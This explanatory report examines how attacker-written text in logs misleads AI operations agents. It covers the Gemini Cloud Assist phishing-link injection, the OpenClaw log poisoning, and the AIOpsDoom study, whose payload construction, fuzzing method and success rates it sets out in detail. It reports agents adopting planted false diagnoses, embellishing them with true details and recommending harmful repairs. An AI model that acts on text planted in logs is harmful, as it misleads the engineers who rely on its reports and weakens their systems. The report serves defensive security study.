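# How forged and injected log records can mislead AI agents and the people who review them

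## How log records reach an AI agent and who can write in them

Telemetry is the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that a computer system produces about itself. Engineers use it to find faults, and security teams use it to find intruders. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. An agent for IT operations might receive an alert, search the logs for a cause, and then restart a server itself or recommend the restart to the engineer on call.

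Some of the text in logs comes from people outside the system. A web server records the browser name that each visitor's software sends, and a login service records the username entered in each attempt. Anyone who can reach the service can therefore add text that the agent will later read alongside the system's own measurements. An attacker can use that text to give the agent instructions or a false explanation, and the agent's report can then mislead the people who rely on it.

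### One request, from browser to action

A record is any stored or returned observation that an agent or a human reviewer relies on. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of operations agents by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes the usual types. Logs are text entries about single events, such as an error. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as processor load or requests per minute. Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it. Monitoring software raises an alert when these data break a rule or look abnormal, for example when a site returns too many "404 page not found" errors within a few minutes.

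An agent usually receives log records as tool output, the text returned when it calls a tool. Tool output also includes emails, database rows and web pages. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP saves developers from building a separate connection to each service.

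Suppose that an outsider asks a web shop for a page that does not exist. The browser sends the path of the page together with some headers, which are short labelled lines of text. The User-Agent header names the browser, and the Referer header gives the page the visitor came from. Both are only claims, and the visitor can replace either with any text. The server looks for the page, fails to find it, and writes a line like this one, in which the bracketed words are placeholders:

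`2026/03/02 14:07:51 [error] "/pages/[TEXT A]" not found, client: 203.0.113.9, server: shop, request: "GET /[TEXT A]", referrer: "[TEXT B]"`

| Part of the line | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Date and time | The server's clock; the outsider only chooses when to send the request |
| "error", "not found" | The server's software, although the outsider provoked the error |
| [TEXT A], the path | The outsider, almost freely, and it appears twice |
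| Client address | The network; the outsider can choose only among addresses they can send from |
| Server name | The operator |
| [TEXT B], the referrer | The outsider, freely |

Pasquini and colleagues mark up a real line of this type in the same way. The path and the referrer are attacker-writable fields, meaning an outsider can choose their content. The outsider can also influence the client address, within limits.

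The line then goes to a log store, which collects entries from many machines, and stays there until a person or program retrieves it. The agent may be started by an alert, a user's ticket, or a scheduled inspection. An outsider can often trigger the alert too, by repeatedly requesting pages that don't exist until the error count crosses the threshold.

The agent investigates step by step. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues document, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o was looking into a fault in a test social network. It listed the available metrics, read three of them, fetched the web server's logs and then read the traces. The outsider's text came in with the logs, at the fifth of six steps. The program around the model adds each tool output to the model's context, the text the model works from. The context already holds the operator's instructions, the alert and the earlier results.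 The model uses all of this to produce its next step, and eventually a diagnosis with a proposed fix. An engineer, or a second agent using a command line, then carries out the fix.

The outsider requested that page without logging in or breaking any access control, and the log store holds exactly what the server wrote.

Web servers are the easiest example because they answer anyone, but other services also log text from strangers. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the security company LevelBlue put text into the User-Agent header of a web request, the username of a failed remote login over SSH, and the account name and domain of a failed Windows login. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team and systems that watch an organisation's alerts; a SIEM is the software that collects its security logs.) Documentation suggested a 20-character limit for the Windows username, but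 the tester sent 120 characters in each of the two Windows fields, and the logged event contained all 240. Microsoft decided that this did not meet its bar for an immediate fix.

In each test, the planted text instructed a model summarising the logs to report a different source address and not to mention the change. All three summaries gave the false address. The Windows summary also named the wrong workstation, which could lead an analyst to investigate a machine that was not involved. LevelBlue shows only one response per planted text, from models it does not name, so the tests show that this can happen but not how often. The stored record still contained the true address, so an analyst who opened the log would have seen it next to the planted text, but one who read only the summary would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

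### Injected, forged and altered records

An injected record is a genuine record of a real event that carries text chosen by an attacker. The shop's error line becomes an injected record if the outsider fills the path or the referrer with text meant for the agent. The planted text is called the payload.

A forged record describes something that never happened, or seems to come from someone who did not write it. Examples are a bug report about an invented crash and a comment that someone else posted under a maintainer's name. An altered record is one that somebody changed or deleted after the system stored it, as when an intruder removes the entries that show their own login.

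The difference matters because the checks that catch one kind will miss another. Hash chains link log entries mathematically so that later changes become visible, but they can't detect a false bug report that the system stored faithfully. Asking the supposed author whether they wrote a comment can expose a forgery. An injected record passes both tests because nobody changed it after storage and the server that appears to have written it did write it. A reader would need provenance for each part of the line, meaning reliable information about who produced the path and who produced the timestamp, but ordinary log text seldom includes this.

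### What different attackers can do

Many outsiders can influence logs only by causing events that the system might record. Pasquini and colleagues focus on this kind of attacker, who cannot change how the system writes its logs, cannot alter old entries, and does not know in advance which fields the system keeps. The attacker's action must produce a record that includes something they typed. Failed operations are likely to do this because engineers want to see the input that caused a failure. Pasquini and colleagues' attack tool therefore provokes errors to plant false explanations in the logs. Metrics are harder to use because an outsider can raise a request count but cannot add text to it unless the system attaches request text as a label.

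An attacker has more freedom where the organisation accepts reports from the public, through a support form, a ticket system, a chat channel or an address that receives crash reports from applications. The attacker writes the whole description and decides when it arrives. Pasquini and colleagues note that a ticket gives an attacker the most control over what the agent sees first, and treat it as the ideal version of setting off an alert. The reported fault need not exist, so the entire record can be forged.

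Other attackers make their text look like something the system itself added. Agents rely on metadata to tell where content came from, such as an author's name, a tool's name, or a marker that closes a quoted document. The model usually receives this metadata as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues describe planted text that copies such a closing marker, so that the model takes what follows for a new instruction from outside the document. They also sketch an email whose body is written to look like an error notice from the search tool and asks the agent to delete a folder. Both examples are illustrations in a position paper, without measured success rates. An attacker may need no more access than it takes to send a web request or a ticket. The danger is greater because the text misrepresents its source, and the same applies to forged authors, page elements and tool results.

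An insider, who may be a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already taken over a machine, can change stored records, for example by deleting an entry or rewriting a timestamp. None of the outsiders above can do this directly. Such access is often close to full control of the machine. Apache's web server manual warns that anyone who can write to the log directory can almost certainly gain the rights of the account that starts the server, normally the "root" account, which has unrestricted access.

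Earlier research on misleading automated defenders assumed attackers near this privileged end. It studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues trained such programs to defend a simulated network of ten machines. The defender saw counts of events, such as file transfers and failed connections, and could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. Against an attacker who followed known methods, the best defenders learned to lure the attacker into stealing a fake file from the decoy. When the attacker also imitated the actions of ordinary users, the defender failed to learn a suitable strategy and lost the real file most of the time.

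That attacker already ran remote-control software with high privileges on the compromised machines. Molina-Markham and colleagues still considered it unrealistic for the attacker to tamper directly with the defender's observations, because encryption and similar means can protect logs and traffic. Their attacker instead changed what happened on the network, which the monitoring software then recorded. *WIP*, Burbano's work-in-progress paper on steering autonomous cyber-defence agents, likewise starts from an attacker who has partially compromised the defending agent. Pasquini and colleagues report that in the published 2025 version, the attacker can create or modify logs and alerts at will.

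Language models make it easier for attackers to try to mislead a defender. An attacker has to take many actions in the right places to mislead a defender that sees only counts, but can reach one that reads English by putting a sentence in a browser header.

### Log injection before language models

Planting text in logs is much older than AI agents. *Log Injection*, an archived wiki page from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), defines the problem as writing unvalidated user input to log files, which lets an attacker forge entries or insert malicious content. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws has listed the same weakness as *CWE-117* since 2006.

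Both use the same example. A program expects a number, receives a word instead, and logs that the word was not a number. An attacker submits the word followed by an encoded line break and text formatted as a log entry. The file now contains two entries, and the second records a user logout that never happened. The attacker has used an attacker-writable field to produce a forged record.

Forged log records were often meant to mislead people. Before versions 1.3.31 and 2.0.49, the Apache web server did not filter control characters from its logs, and these can move the cursor or erase text on a terminal. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2001-1556* (2001), an attacker could use them to hide requests and fake source addresses when an administrator viewed the file with standard Unix commands. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a crafted username that makes failed logins look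 successful, which might frame an innocent user. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) gives an example in its coding rules of a split log entry that misleads an auditor.

Attackers can use injected log records against programs as well as human readers. OWASP describes planted scripts that run when somebody opens the log in a vulnerable web page, and planted code that a server may execute if the log file sits in a public directory. An attacker can also break the file's format so that automatic processing fails.

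These attacks depend on special characters, such as line breaks, control codes and angle brackets, and the remedies deal with those characters. CodeQL's *Log Injection*, guidance that accompanies a code-scanning tool, recommends removing line breaks from user input in plain-text logs, encoding user input in logs displayed as web pages, and clearly marking which part of an entry came from the user. MITRE advises accepting only input that fits a strict specification and warns against relying on a list of bad inputs, because the list will miss some.

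### When commands and evidence arrive as one text

A payload for a language model can be an ordinary sentence. It needs no line break, it fits inside the quotation marks of the referrer field, and every parser handles the line correctly. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that strict log formatting and the usual sanitising do not stop their attack, since the attack never disturbs the format. (A rule that restricts a field to digits would still keep sentences out, but nobody can restrict a browser name or a search query that far without losing information.)

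In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the defences against SQL injection have no exact equivalent for prompt injection. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as part of a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Training and labels can make a model more likely to treat a passage as data, but David C thinks they may never remove the risk entirely.

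This route of attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker influences a model through material it retrieves, without access to its instructions or its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Instructions on a web page, invisible to human visitors, affected the chatbot when it read the page. The paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running an arbitrary program. Its attacker typically controls a whole web page or email, whereas someone who writes through a log controls only a fragment of a line, surrounded by text the system produced. That leaves less room for instructions, but the surrounding text can make the fragment look trustworthy to the model.

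A payload can work as a command or as evidence. LevelBlue's planted texts were commands to the summarising model, which makes them instruction injection. A payload that works as evidence contains no command. It might only state, falsely, that an outdated component caused the errors. Because the agent's job is to look for causes, it may accept the statement and choose the harmful repair itself. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore LevelBlue's commands, but it would still read the false cause as data and would need some other basis for rejecting it.

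For this reason David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged party can persuade it to use. The post recommends limiting what the system can do, with ordinary software outside the model enforcing the limits. It also repeats a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple to apply to an assistant that reads a stranger's email, but awkward for an operations agent. Any visitor can write in the web server's log, and a visitor has no right to restart servers or install software, yet an operator may have deployed the agent to read that log and then do those things.

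### How much an alert is worth

A small calculation shows why the question of who can write a record matters even when most records are true. The figures are an illustration and do not come from any measured system. Divide time into periods, say hours, and suppose that 1% of periods contain a real intrusion. An alert fires in 90% of those periods and in 1% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an intrusion given an alert is

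(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0090 / 0.0189 ≈ 48%.

In 10,000 periods there would be 189 alerts, and 90 of them would be real. An alert like that deserves somebody's attention at once.

Now let an attacker also forge the alert in half of all periods, whether or not an intrusion is under way. The alert then appears whenever the detector fires or the attacker forges it. In periods with an intrusion this happens 95% of the time (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5), and in the others 50.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5). The chance becomes

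(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.505) ≈ 1.9%.

That is about 2%, barely above the 1% a reader would have assumed without any alert. The detector is as good as before, but its alert has lost nearly all its value because someone else can produce the same alert. Much less forgery also does damage. If the alert is forged in one period in ten, the chance is about 8%, and if it is forged in one in a hundred, the chance is about 31%.

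A reader who knew about the forgery could ignore these alerts, but would then miss every intrusion that only this detector reveals. Attackers can also suppress real alerts. An insider could do this by deleting records, and an outsider by planting text that leads the agent to dismiss what it found. Suppose that, with no forgery, an attacker suppresses half of the alerts that real intrusions would have triggered. Of 100 intrusions, 55 would then raise no alert, instead of 10. The chance that a quiet period hides an intrusion would rise only from about 0.1% to 0.6%, so a reader who sees no alert would have little reason to suspect that more than half of intrusions raise none.

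## Gemini Cloud Assist and OpenClaw: instructions planted through web request headers

Gemini Cloud Assist is Google's AI assistant for engineers who run servers and programs on Google Cloud. One of its features explains log entries in plain language. In December 2024, Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, reported to Google that a stranger could send one web request and use this feature to show an engineer a phishing link, which leads to a fake page built to steal passwords.

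Early in 2026 another security company, Eye Security, found a similar weakness in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw could read its own log and run commands, so planted text might have done more harm there. In Eye Security's test, however, the agent recognised the text as an attack.

### How a browser name became a phishing link

Tenable first described the attack in a short advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (March 2025), and then in a longer post, *The Trifecta* (September 2025). Matan's mock victim had a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs each time it receives a request. Matan sent it a request with instructions for Gemini in the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser. Google's logging service stored the header with the request's other details.

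Matan then played the victim, opening the entry in Google's log viewer and clicking the "Explain this log entry" button. According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, this button sends the entry's text to the assistant with a ready-made prompt asking for a summary. Gemini's answer repeated the attacker's message and included the link, which SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes as leading to a Google phishing page. In Tenable's video of the attack, the attacker obtains the victim's login details.

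In Google's structured log entries, quotation marks enclose each value and curly brackets enclose groups of fields. Matan's planted text began with characters that close the User-Agent value and the brackets around it. Tenable explains that this led Gemini to read the instructions that followed as separate from the log entry. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trick with the marker that closes a quoted document. Tenable does not report whether the instructions would have worked without these closing characters.

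The engineer was unlikely to notice this. The interface shortened the prompt it had sent to Gemini and showed the full log text only if the engineer opened "Additional prompt details". Few people would have opened it, because they ask for a summary to avoid reading the raw entry.

They didn't need to select the poisoned entry either. Any question that made Gemini search the logs could lead it to read the entry, such as Tenable's example of an engineer asking why an application works for some users and fails for others. That engineer has no particular log entry in mind and may never learn which ones Gemini read.

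### What the attacker could reach

The attacker needed no account with the victim and no password. The service had to be reachable over the network, but it did not have to give the attacker permission to use it. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that strangers could write to in this way, including web applications, virtual machines, load balancers and file storage. An attacker could therefore send the same text to many services and wait for someone to ask Gemini about a log. The attack's main weakness was that the text did nothing until a user of the assistant happened to call it up.

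Tenable also proposed a more serious version of the attack. Gemini Cloud Assist could query a Google service that lists everything a customer runs in the cloud. An attacker might plant text instructing the assistant to look up publicly exposed resources or mistakes in access permissions and put the results in a link's address. If the engineer clicked the link, the browser would send the data to the attacker's server. Tenable says this "should be possible" because the assistant had the necessary permission, but it demonstrated only the phishing link.

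The button alone may not have been enough for the larger attack. According to Google's current documentation, the summary uses only the text of the selected entry, not information from other entries or resources, though the feature may have worked differently in 2024. A question typed into the chat seems like a better route, because the assistant has to query the customer's project there anyway.

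Tenable showed that text from an anonymous web request could pass through a Google product and appear to an engineer as part of the assistant's answer. It published one successful demonstration and did not say how many attempts failed. Its advisory rated the risk as medium.

In *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk abstract, Matan says he also examined Microsoft's Azure Copilot, which did "not yet seem to be mature enough" to be susceptible. Improving the product could therefore make it susceptible.

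### Google stops displaying links

Google acknowledged the report on the day it arrived, 19 December 2024, and confirmed the problem on 2 January 2025. It paid Matan a bounty in February and told Tenable on 5 March, 76 days after the report, that it had fixed the flaw. Tenable published its advisory two weeks later.

The fix changed how the assistant displays links in its log summaries. The links are no longer clickable, and the full web address now appears next to the word "link", which used to appear alone. Engineers can see when an address doesn't belong to Google, and they can't send data to an attacker with one careless click.

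Tenable mentions no change to what the model reads. Google may have made other, undescribed changes, but the one Tenable reports leaves the planted text in the log and the prompt, where it can still affect the wording of a summary. Google's change would not have stopped LevelBlue's false summaries, which could mislead an analyst without a link.

### An agent that read its own log

OpenClaw connects a language model to its owner's messages, email, cloud accounts and command line. Its first code dated from 25 November 2025, and by mid-February it had 196,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026).

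Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the company discovered the flaw. Its researchers had installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac Mini and run into configuration problems, so they asked the agent to diagnose them. The agent read its own logs and repeatedly found the mistake. When the researchers looked at the same logs, they saw thousands of warnings, some of which contained User-Agent values supplied by outside programs.

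These warnings came from the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that accepts connections. Programs connect to it by WebSocket, which starts with an ordinary web request, including headers, and then keeps a two-way channel open. If a program disconnected before completing the opening exchange, the gateway logged a warning with exact copies of the User-Agent header and the Origin header, which names the website that a request comes from. A stranger without a password could trigger the warning by disconnecting early, and could put almost 14,800 characters of their own text in it.

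Outsiders could reach only some gateways. OpenClaw's *Security*, the project's documentation, says that a regular installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Container images, which are ready-made packages for running the software on servers, accept outside connections by default. Eye Security's customers ran OpenClaw on laptops that seemed closed to the internet, but the company cites data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, showing more than 10,000 reachable installations.

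For its test, Eye Security wrote a small program that put a long text in the Origin header. The text began with an imitation of the end of the current log record, continued with a "skill" (a set of instructions for the agent) of about 13,000 bytes, and ended with an imitation of the start of another record. This was meant to make the agent treat the instructions as coming from somewhere other than a failed connection.

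The researchers then asked the agent to debug the installation. It read the planted text, warned them about a possible prompt injection and did not act on it. Eye Security says it could not "reliably" get the agent to obey, and credits guardrails. But the warning appeared in the agent's own chat, so the model itself may have recognised the attack without a separate filter.

The test showed that an outsider's text could reach the agent's context, but not that it could control the agent. Eye Security does not name the model or say how many trials it ran, and it thinks a determined attacker could write something more convincing. That seems likely, because thousands of words of instructions look odd where a website's name belongs, and a short, plausible remark about the fault would stand out much less. Agents have acted on planted text in other cases, such as fake reports sent to the error-tracking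 service Sentry. *LogJack* (2026) measured how eight models respond to poisoned cloud logs.

### OpenClaw's fix and its severity score

The official advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), appeared on 17 February, the same day as Eye Security's report. It lists all versions up to 2026.2.12 as affected and 2026.2.13 as fixed, and rates the flaw's severity as "low". According to the advisory, the danger depends on what later reads the log, and the impact is limited for owners who never give logs to a language model or other automation.

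GitLab (2026), in a database entry under the same title, rates the flaw's severity at 3.1 out of 10 and classifies it under CWE-117, MITRE's entry for log injection. The score comes from CVSS, a standard formula that combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does. The attacker can work over a network without an account, but the attack is complex and a user has to do something first. Under the score's assumptions, the attacker might change a little data or behaviour, but no secrets leak and nothing stops working.

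That last assumption is open to question. Eye Security lists the disclosure of data and the misuse of connected accounts as possible results, and an agent with access to its owner's email could disclose a lot. If the difficulty stays the same and all three kinds of damage get the highest value, the formula gives 7.5, which counts as high. The low score fits what Eye Security demonstrated, but it is a much weaker guide to the risk in an installation where a less capable model reads the log and has permission to run commands.

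OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the problem even though the attack required both prompt injection and exposure to the public internet, which the project's security policy places out of scope. Eye Security calls their response quick and professional.

OpenClaw's *Gateway*, the code change that closed the flaw, replaces control and invisible formatting characters with spaces and cuts each value to 300 characters. It does this to the two headers that Eye Security named, two other headers that the gateway logged, and the reason a program gives for disconnecting. The OpenClaw (2026) release notes accurately describe the change as meant to "reduce" the risk of log poisoning.

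The length limit provides most of the protection. Eye Security's 13,000-byte skill no longer fits, but 300 characters still leave room for about fifty words, and the filter leaves ordinary words and punctuation unchanged. The text that LevelBlue planted in Windows login fields would have fit. An attacker can also fill several fields at once, or connect again and leave another warning.

GitHub's advisory recommends that owners update, treat logs as untrusted when an AI helps with debugging, avoid automatically carrying out instructions found in them, and restrict who can reach the gateway. Eye Security had suggested that the maintainers go further and design the system so that agents don't read raw logs containing outsiders' text. That would have blocked this route regardless of what the text said, but the agent would also have lost some of the information it used to repair its own installation.

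Such text could also reach OpenClaw by a route other than logs, which shortening log headers does not block. GitLab's *Lower-trust background runtime output is injected into trusted System* (April 2026) describes a flaw through which output from background programs could reach the model as trusted system events.

### A person reads the answer, or the agent acts on it

Matan's attack required an engineer to believe the summary, then follow the link and type in a password. A suspicious engineer could have stopped at either point. With OpenClaw, the owner might only ask the agent to fix a problem. The agent that reads the log can also change settings and run commands, so if the planted text misleads it, the owner may find out only after it has acted.

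Tenable's planted text worked on Gemini Cloud Assist, which could do little more than display it. Eye Security's attempt failed on OpenClaw, an agent that could have done real damage. These results don't show that OpenClaw was more resistant to planted instructions, because the two tests used different models, texts and tasks.

Google's product has meanwhile become more like OpenClaw. In April, Bachman and Envid (2026) announced in *Gemini Cloud Assist* that the assistant can automate operations through the command-line tools engineers use to manage Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's overview, customers can also set an alert to start an investigation automatically. The assistant then analyses the issue in the background and recommends next steps.

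In that arrangement, nobody has to click a button. An attacker could also choose when the assistant starts investigating, because outsiders can often set off alerts. Google runs this background work under a separate account with limited permissions and logs what the assistant does. The permissions limit the damage from a misled investigation if customers keep them narrow. Tenable's test predates these features and doesn't show how often planted text would mislead them.

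## AIOpsDoom: false explanations planted in error logs

Pasquini and colleagues measured how often planted log text misleads agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, is named after AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations". It triggers errors in a web application so that the application's logs fill with a false explanation of those errors and a harmful fix. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 recommended the harmful fix in 90% of 180 trials. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

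In *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), a CyberWire podcast interview, Pasquini explained why the attack targets operations agents. Misleading an ordinary assistant can make it leak information, but operations agents have administrator privileges, so they can install software or change how the network routes traffic.

### What the attacker needs

The attack requires a target that uses an operations agent and has a public interface, such as a website. The target's telemetry must also record something that visitors send, which Pasquini and colleagues expect of almost any system with such an agent.

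The attacker has no special access and doesn't know which language model the agent uses or how the agent works. They also don't know whether the agent carries out repairs itself or passes them to an engineer, so the harmful repair has to look routine enough for a person to approve.

Attackers can also plant text in file names. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes an AI system for investigating intrusions, points out that anyone who writes a file to cloud storage chooses its name, and that the provider's logs repeat that name exactly. Decoys make this worse because defenders set them up to attract intruders, and an intruder who can write to one can therefore expect a defender to read the text.

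### From a port scan to a harmful repair

The attacker starts with a port scan, which shows what services a machine offers to the network and often which versions it runs. With this information the attacker chooses a harmful repair. The trials used three:

- adding a package source that the attacker controls, from which the server would then install software, so that the attacker could run any code on it
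- downgrading a program to an older version with a known security flaw
- weakening the configuration, for example by switching the system's health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections

GPT-4.1 then writes the payload. It receives the scan results, the alert the attacker expects to cause and the repair the attacker wants, and it writes explanations that connect them. In one example from Pasquini and colleagues, the scan had found ten services, the alert was about failing logins, and the attacker wanted the operator to open port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. The model wrote one explanation for each service, and all ten recommended opening that port. In half of the main trials, the agent that read the payload also ran on GPT-4.1.

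Next, a crawler maps the application. It records the requests a browser sends while someone uses the site and keeps those that accept input, such as logins and purchases.

A fuzzer then resends these requests with the payload in place of the normal values. (Fuzzers are programs that feed a system malformed input, usually to find out what breaks.) The fuzzer changes form fields, cookies and headers one at a time, but leaves login tokens alone so that the application still processes the request. It also adds new fields and requests pages that don't exist. It tries all these variations because the attacker can't see which requests appear in the logs. It sends them in random order because agents often read only the most recent entries.

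In one demonstration, 120 requests to a test social network produced 29 pieces of telemetry that contained the payload.

In the main trials, the same requests set off the alert, which the monitoring software raised after more than 100 "not found" or "server error" responses within 60 seconds. The agent then investigated errors the attacker had caused, using logs that contained the attacker's explanation for them.

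If the agent accepts the explanation, it submits the attacker's repair as its own recommendation. Once the repair is in place, the attacker can exploit the weakened system, for instance through the known flaw in the older version.

### A username that explained the errors

The paper follows one attack in detail. The target was SocialNet, a test social network made up of more than twenty small services, and the agent used GPT-4o. One of the fuzzer's requests asked to follow another user, and it gave the payload as that user's name. SocialNet found no such user and wrote an error like this, shortened here and with placeholders for the payload:

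`[error] Follow Failed: User: [FALSE CAUSE; HARMFUL REPAIR] is not registered, client: 203.0.113.9, request: "POST /api/user/follow/..."`

The false cause was that the web server did not support the current version of SSL, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The harmful repair was to add the attacker's package source and upgrade the web server.

An engineer who read this line would have had good reasons to doubt it. People don't normally put repair advice in a username, and the explanation is technically wrong. A "404 not found" response means that the server read the request and found nothing at that address. If the browser and server had failed to agree on encryption, the server could not have read the request, and the visitor would have seen a connection error.

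The extended version of the paper includes an example of the agent's reasoning before and after it read the planted text. At first, the agent noted no clear anomaly in the metrics and wrote that the 404 errors might come from missing resources or faulty routing. It planned to read the logs of several services, starting with the web server. After reading the planted text, it wrote that the logs had revealed the cause and suggested a repair, so the next step was to submit its findings. It had not yet opened the logs of the other services on its list.

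Agents take similar shortcuts when nobody is attacking them. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnoses of faults in systems made of many small services. Agents that named the right faulty component often failed to work out how the fault had spread between services. An agent that skips this step is less likely to notice that a proposed cause could not have produced the errors. The study also tested a prototype that targets common diagnostic mistakes. It improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points but was not tested against planted explanations.

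### True details in a false diagnosis

The SocialNet agent's diagnosis blamed an outdated web server and gave the exact version, "openresty/1.15.8.1rc1". The payload contained no version number, but the agent found one on the system and added it to the explanation it had copied.

Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add details like this. They warn that these details make a false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer or to another model checking the agent's work. An engineer who looked up the version number would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis more.

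In one SocialNet trial in the extended version, the payload blamed the 404 errors on SSL and recommended unencrypted health checks. The agent supplied the missing mechanism, writing that browsers could not set up encryption, so the server failed to recognise the addresses they requested and returned 404s "instead of a proper protocol or connection error". This explanation is false, but it answers the objection a knowledgeable engineer would raise.

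In another trial, the payload attributed the errors to an incompatibility between the web server and the database. The agent added that the errors began after a recent restart or redeployment of the web server. This may well have been true, because the researchers redeployed the application before every trial, but it was unrelated to the errors. An agent working on the test booking site HotelReservation advised trying the attacker's upgrade in a test environment first, which made the dangerous recommendation sound careful.

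Pasquini and colleagues describe the added details as not publicly available. The version number seems to be public, though, because the payload in a later test contained the same number, and the attack tool builds its payloads from port scans. The number could still make the diagnosis more convincing, since that depends on it being correct, not secret. But no engineers took part in the study, so it doesn't show how much these details would influence a reviewer.

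### Adversarial reward-hacking

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system exploits an accidental loophole to score well without doing what its designers intended. Pasquini's example in the CyberWire interview is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dust it collects. It can earn more by dropping the dust and collecting it again, which leaves the floor dirty. In the attack on operations agents, the attacker creates the loophole deliberately by placing a ready-made but false solution in the logs.

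The comparison is loose because nobody scores the agent while it investigates, but both systems settle for something that looks like success.

The payload consists of a "lead", which gives a plausible cause for the errors the agent is investigating, and a "body", which gives a repair that would make sense if that cause were real. The attacker can match the lead to the alert because they also trigger the alert.

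The fuzzer adds a label to each copy of the payload, chosen at random from a prepared collection. Some labels present the payload as a solution, and others as a hint from a human or a suggestion from an AI. They help separate the payload from the surrounding log text and misstate who wrote it. Pasquini and colleagues found the labels especially effective with more capable models such as GPT-4.1.

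The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and the payload supplies both. The repair may be worded as an instruction, but the agent can follow it without abandoning its task. Because the payload serves mainly as evidence, a model trained to ignore planted commands may still accept it.

To test how much the false explanations mattered, the team replaced them with ten stock phrases people use to manipulate chatbots, followed by the same harmful repair. Some phrases told the model to ignore its previous instructions, and others asked it to play a character without ethical limits. The test used SocialNet, GPT-4o and the simpler of the study's two agent designs, a combination that was easy to attack. The team also switched off GPT-4o's external safeguards so that a separate filter would not block the phrases before they reached the model.

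None of the phrases worked. In 53.6% of runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures, in 42.9% it ignored the text, and in 3.6% it ran out of steps. (According to the paper, each of the ten phrases was tested three times, but these percentages fit 28 runs, not 30.) With the same agent, model and application, the false explanations succeeded in all 15 trials.

The stock phrases were a weak comparison, however. One is a complaint about a late order, and another is a request for a villain's speech for a role-playing game, text that stands out in a web server's log. In the test, phrases copied from chatbot attacks failed, but an instruction written to suit a log might do better. LevelBlue's planted instructions, for example, changed all three log summaries it showed.

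### Results of the 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that provides working applications and agents to manage them. They tested two agent designs on three applications: SocialNet, HotelReservation, and an online shop called AstronomyShop. ReAct, a standard design, alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Flash also supervises the workflow and can draw on past failures.

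Each agent ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the attacker tried to trigger each of the three harmful repairs, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The team ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and before every run they reset the application and installed it on fresh virtual machines.

An attack counted as successful if the repair the agent submitted matched the one the attacker wanted, as judged by a separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It counted as a failure if the agent submitted nothing within 35 steps. The researchers checked 20 of o4-mini's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. A judge that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time, so the true success rate could be a few points higher or lower. Large errors seem unlikely, though, because comparing two short recommendations is easy.

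The extended version lists the result for every combination. Added up by application and model, the successful attacks were:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| All three | 86 of 90 (96%) | 76 of 90 (84%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |

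The agent's design made little difference to the attack, which succeeded in 91% of trials with ReAct and 89% with Flash. Attacks that suggested a downgrade succeeded most often, in 93% of trials, compared with 88% for each of the other repairs. On SocialNet and AstronomyShop, the agents recommended the downgrade in all 40 trials. Pasquini and colleagues think downgrades succeeded more often because returning to an earlier version is a normal response to an incident.

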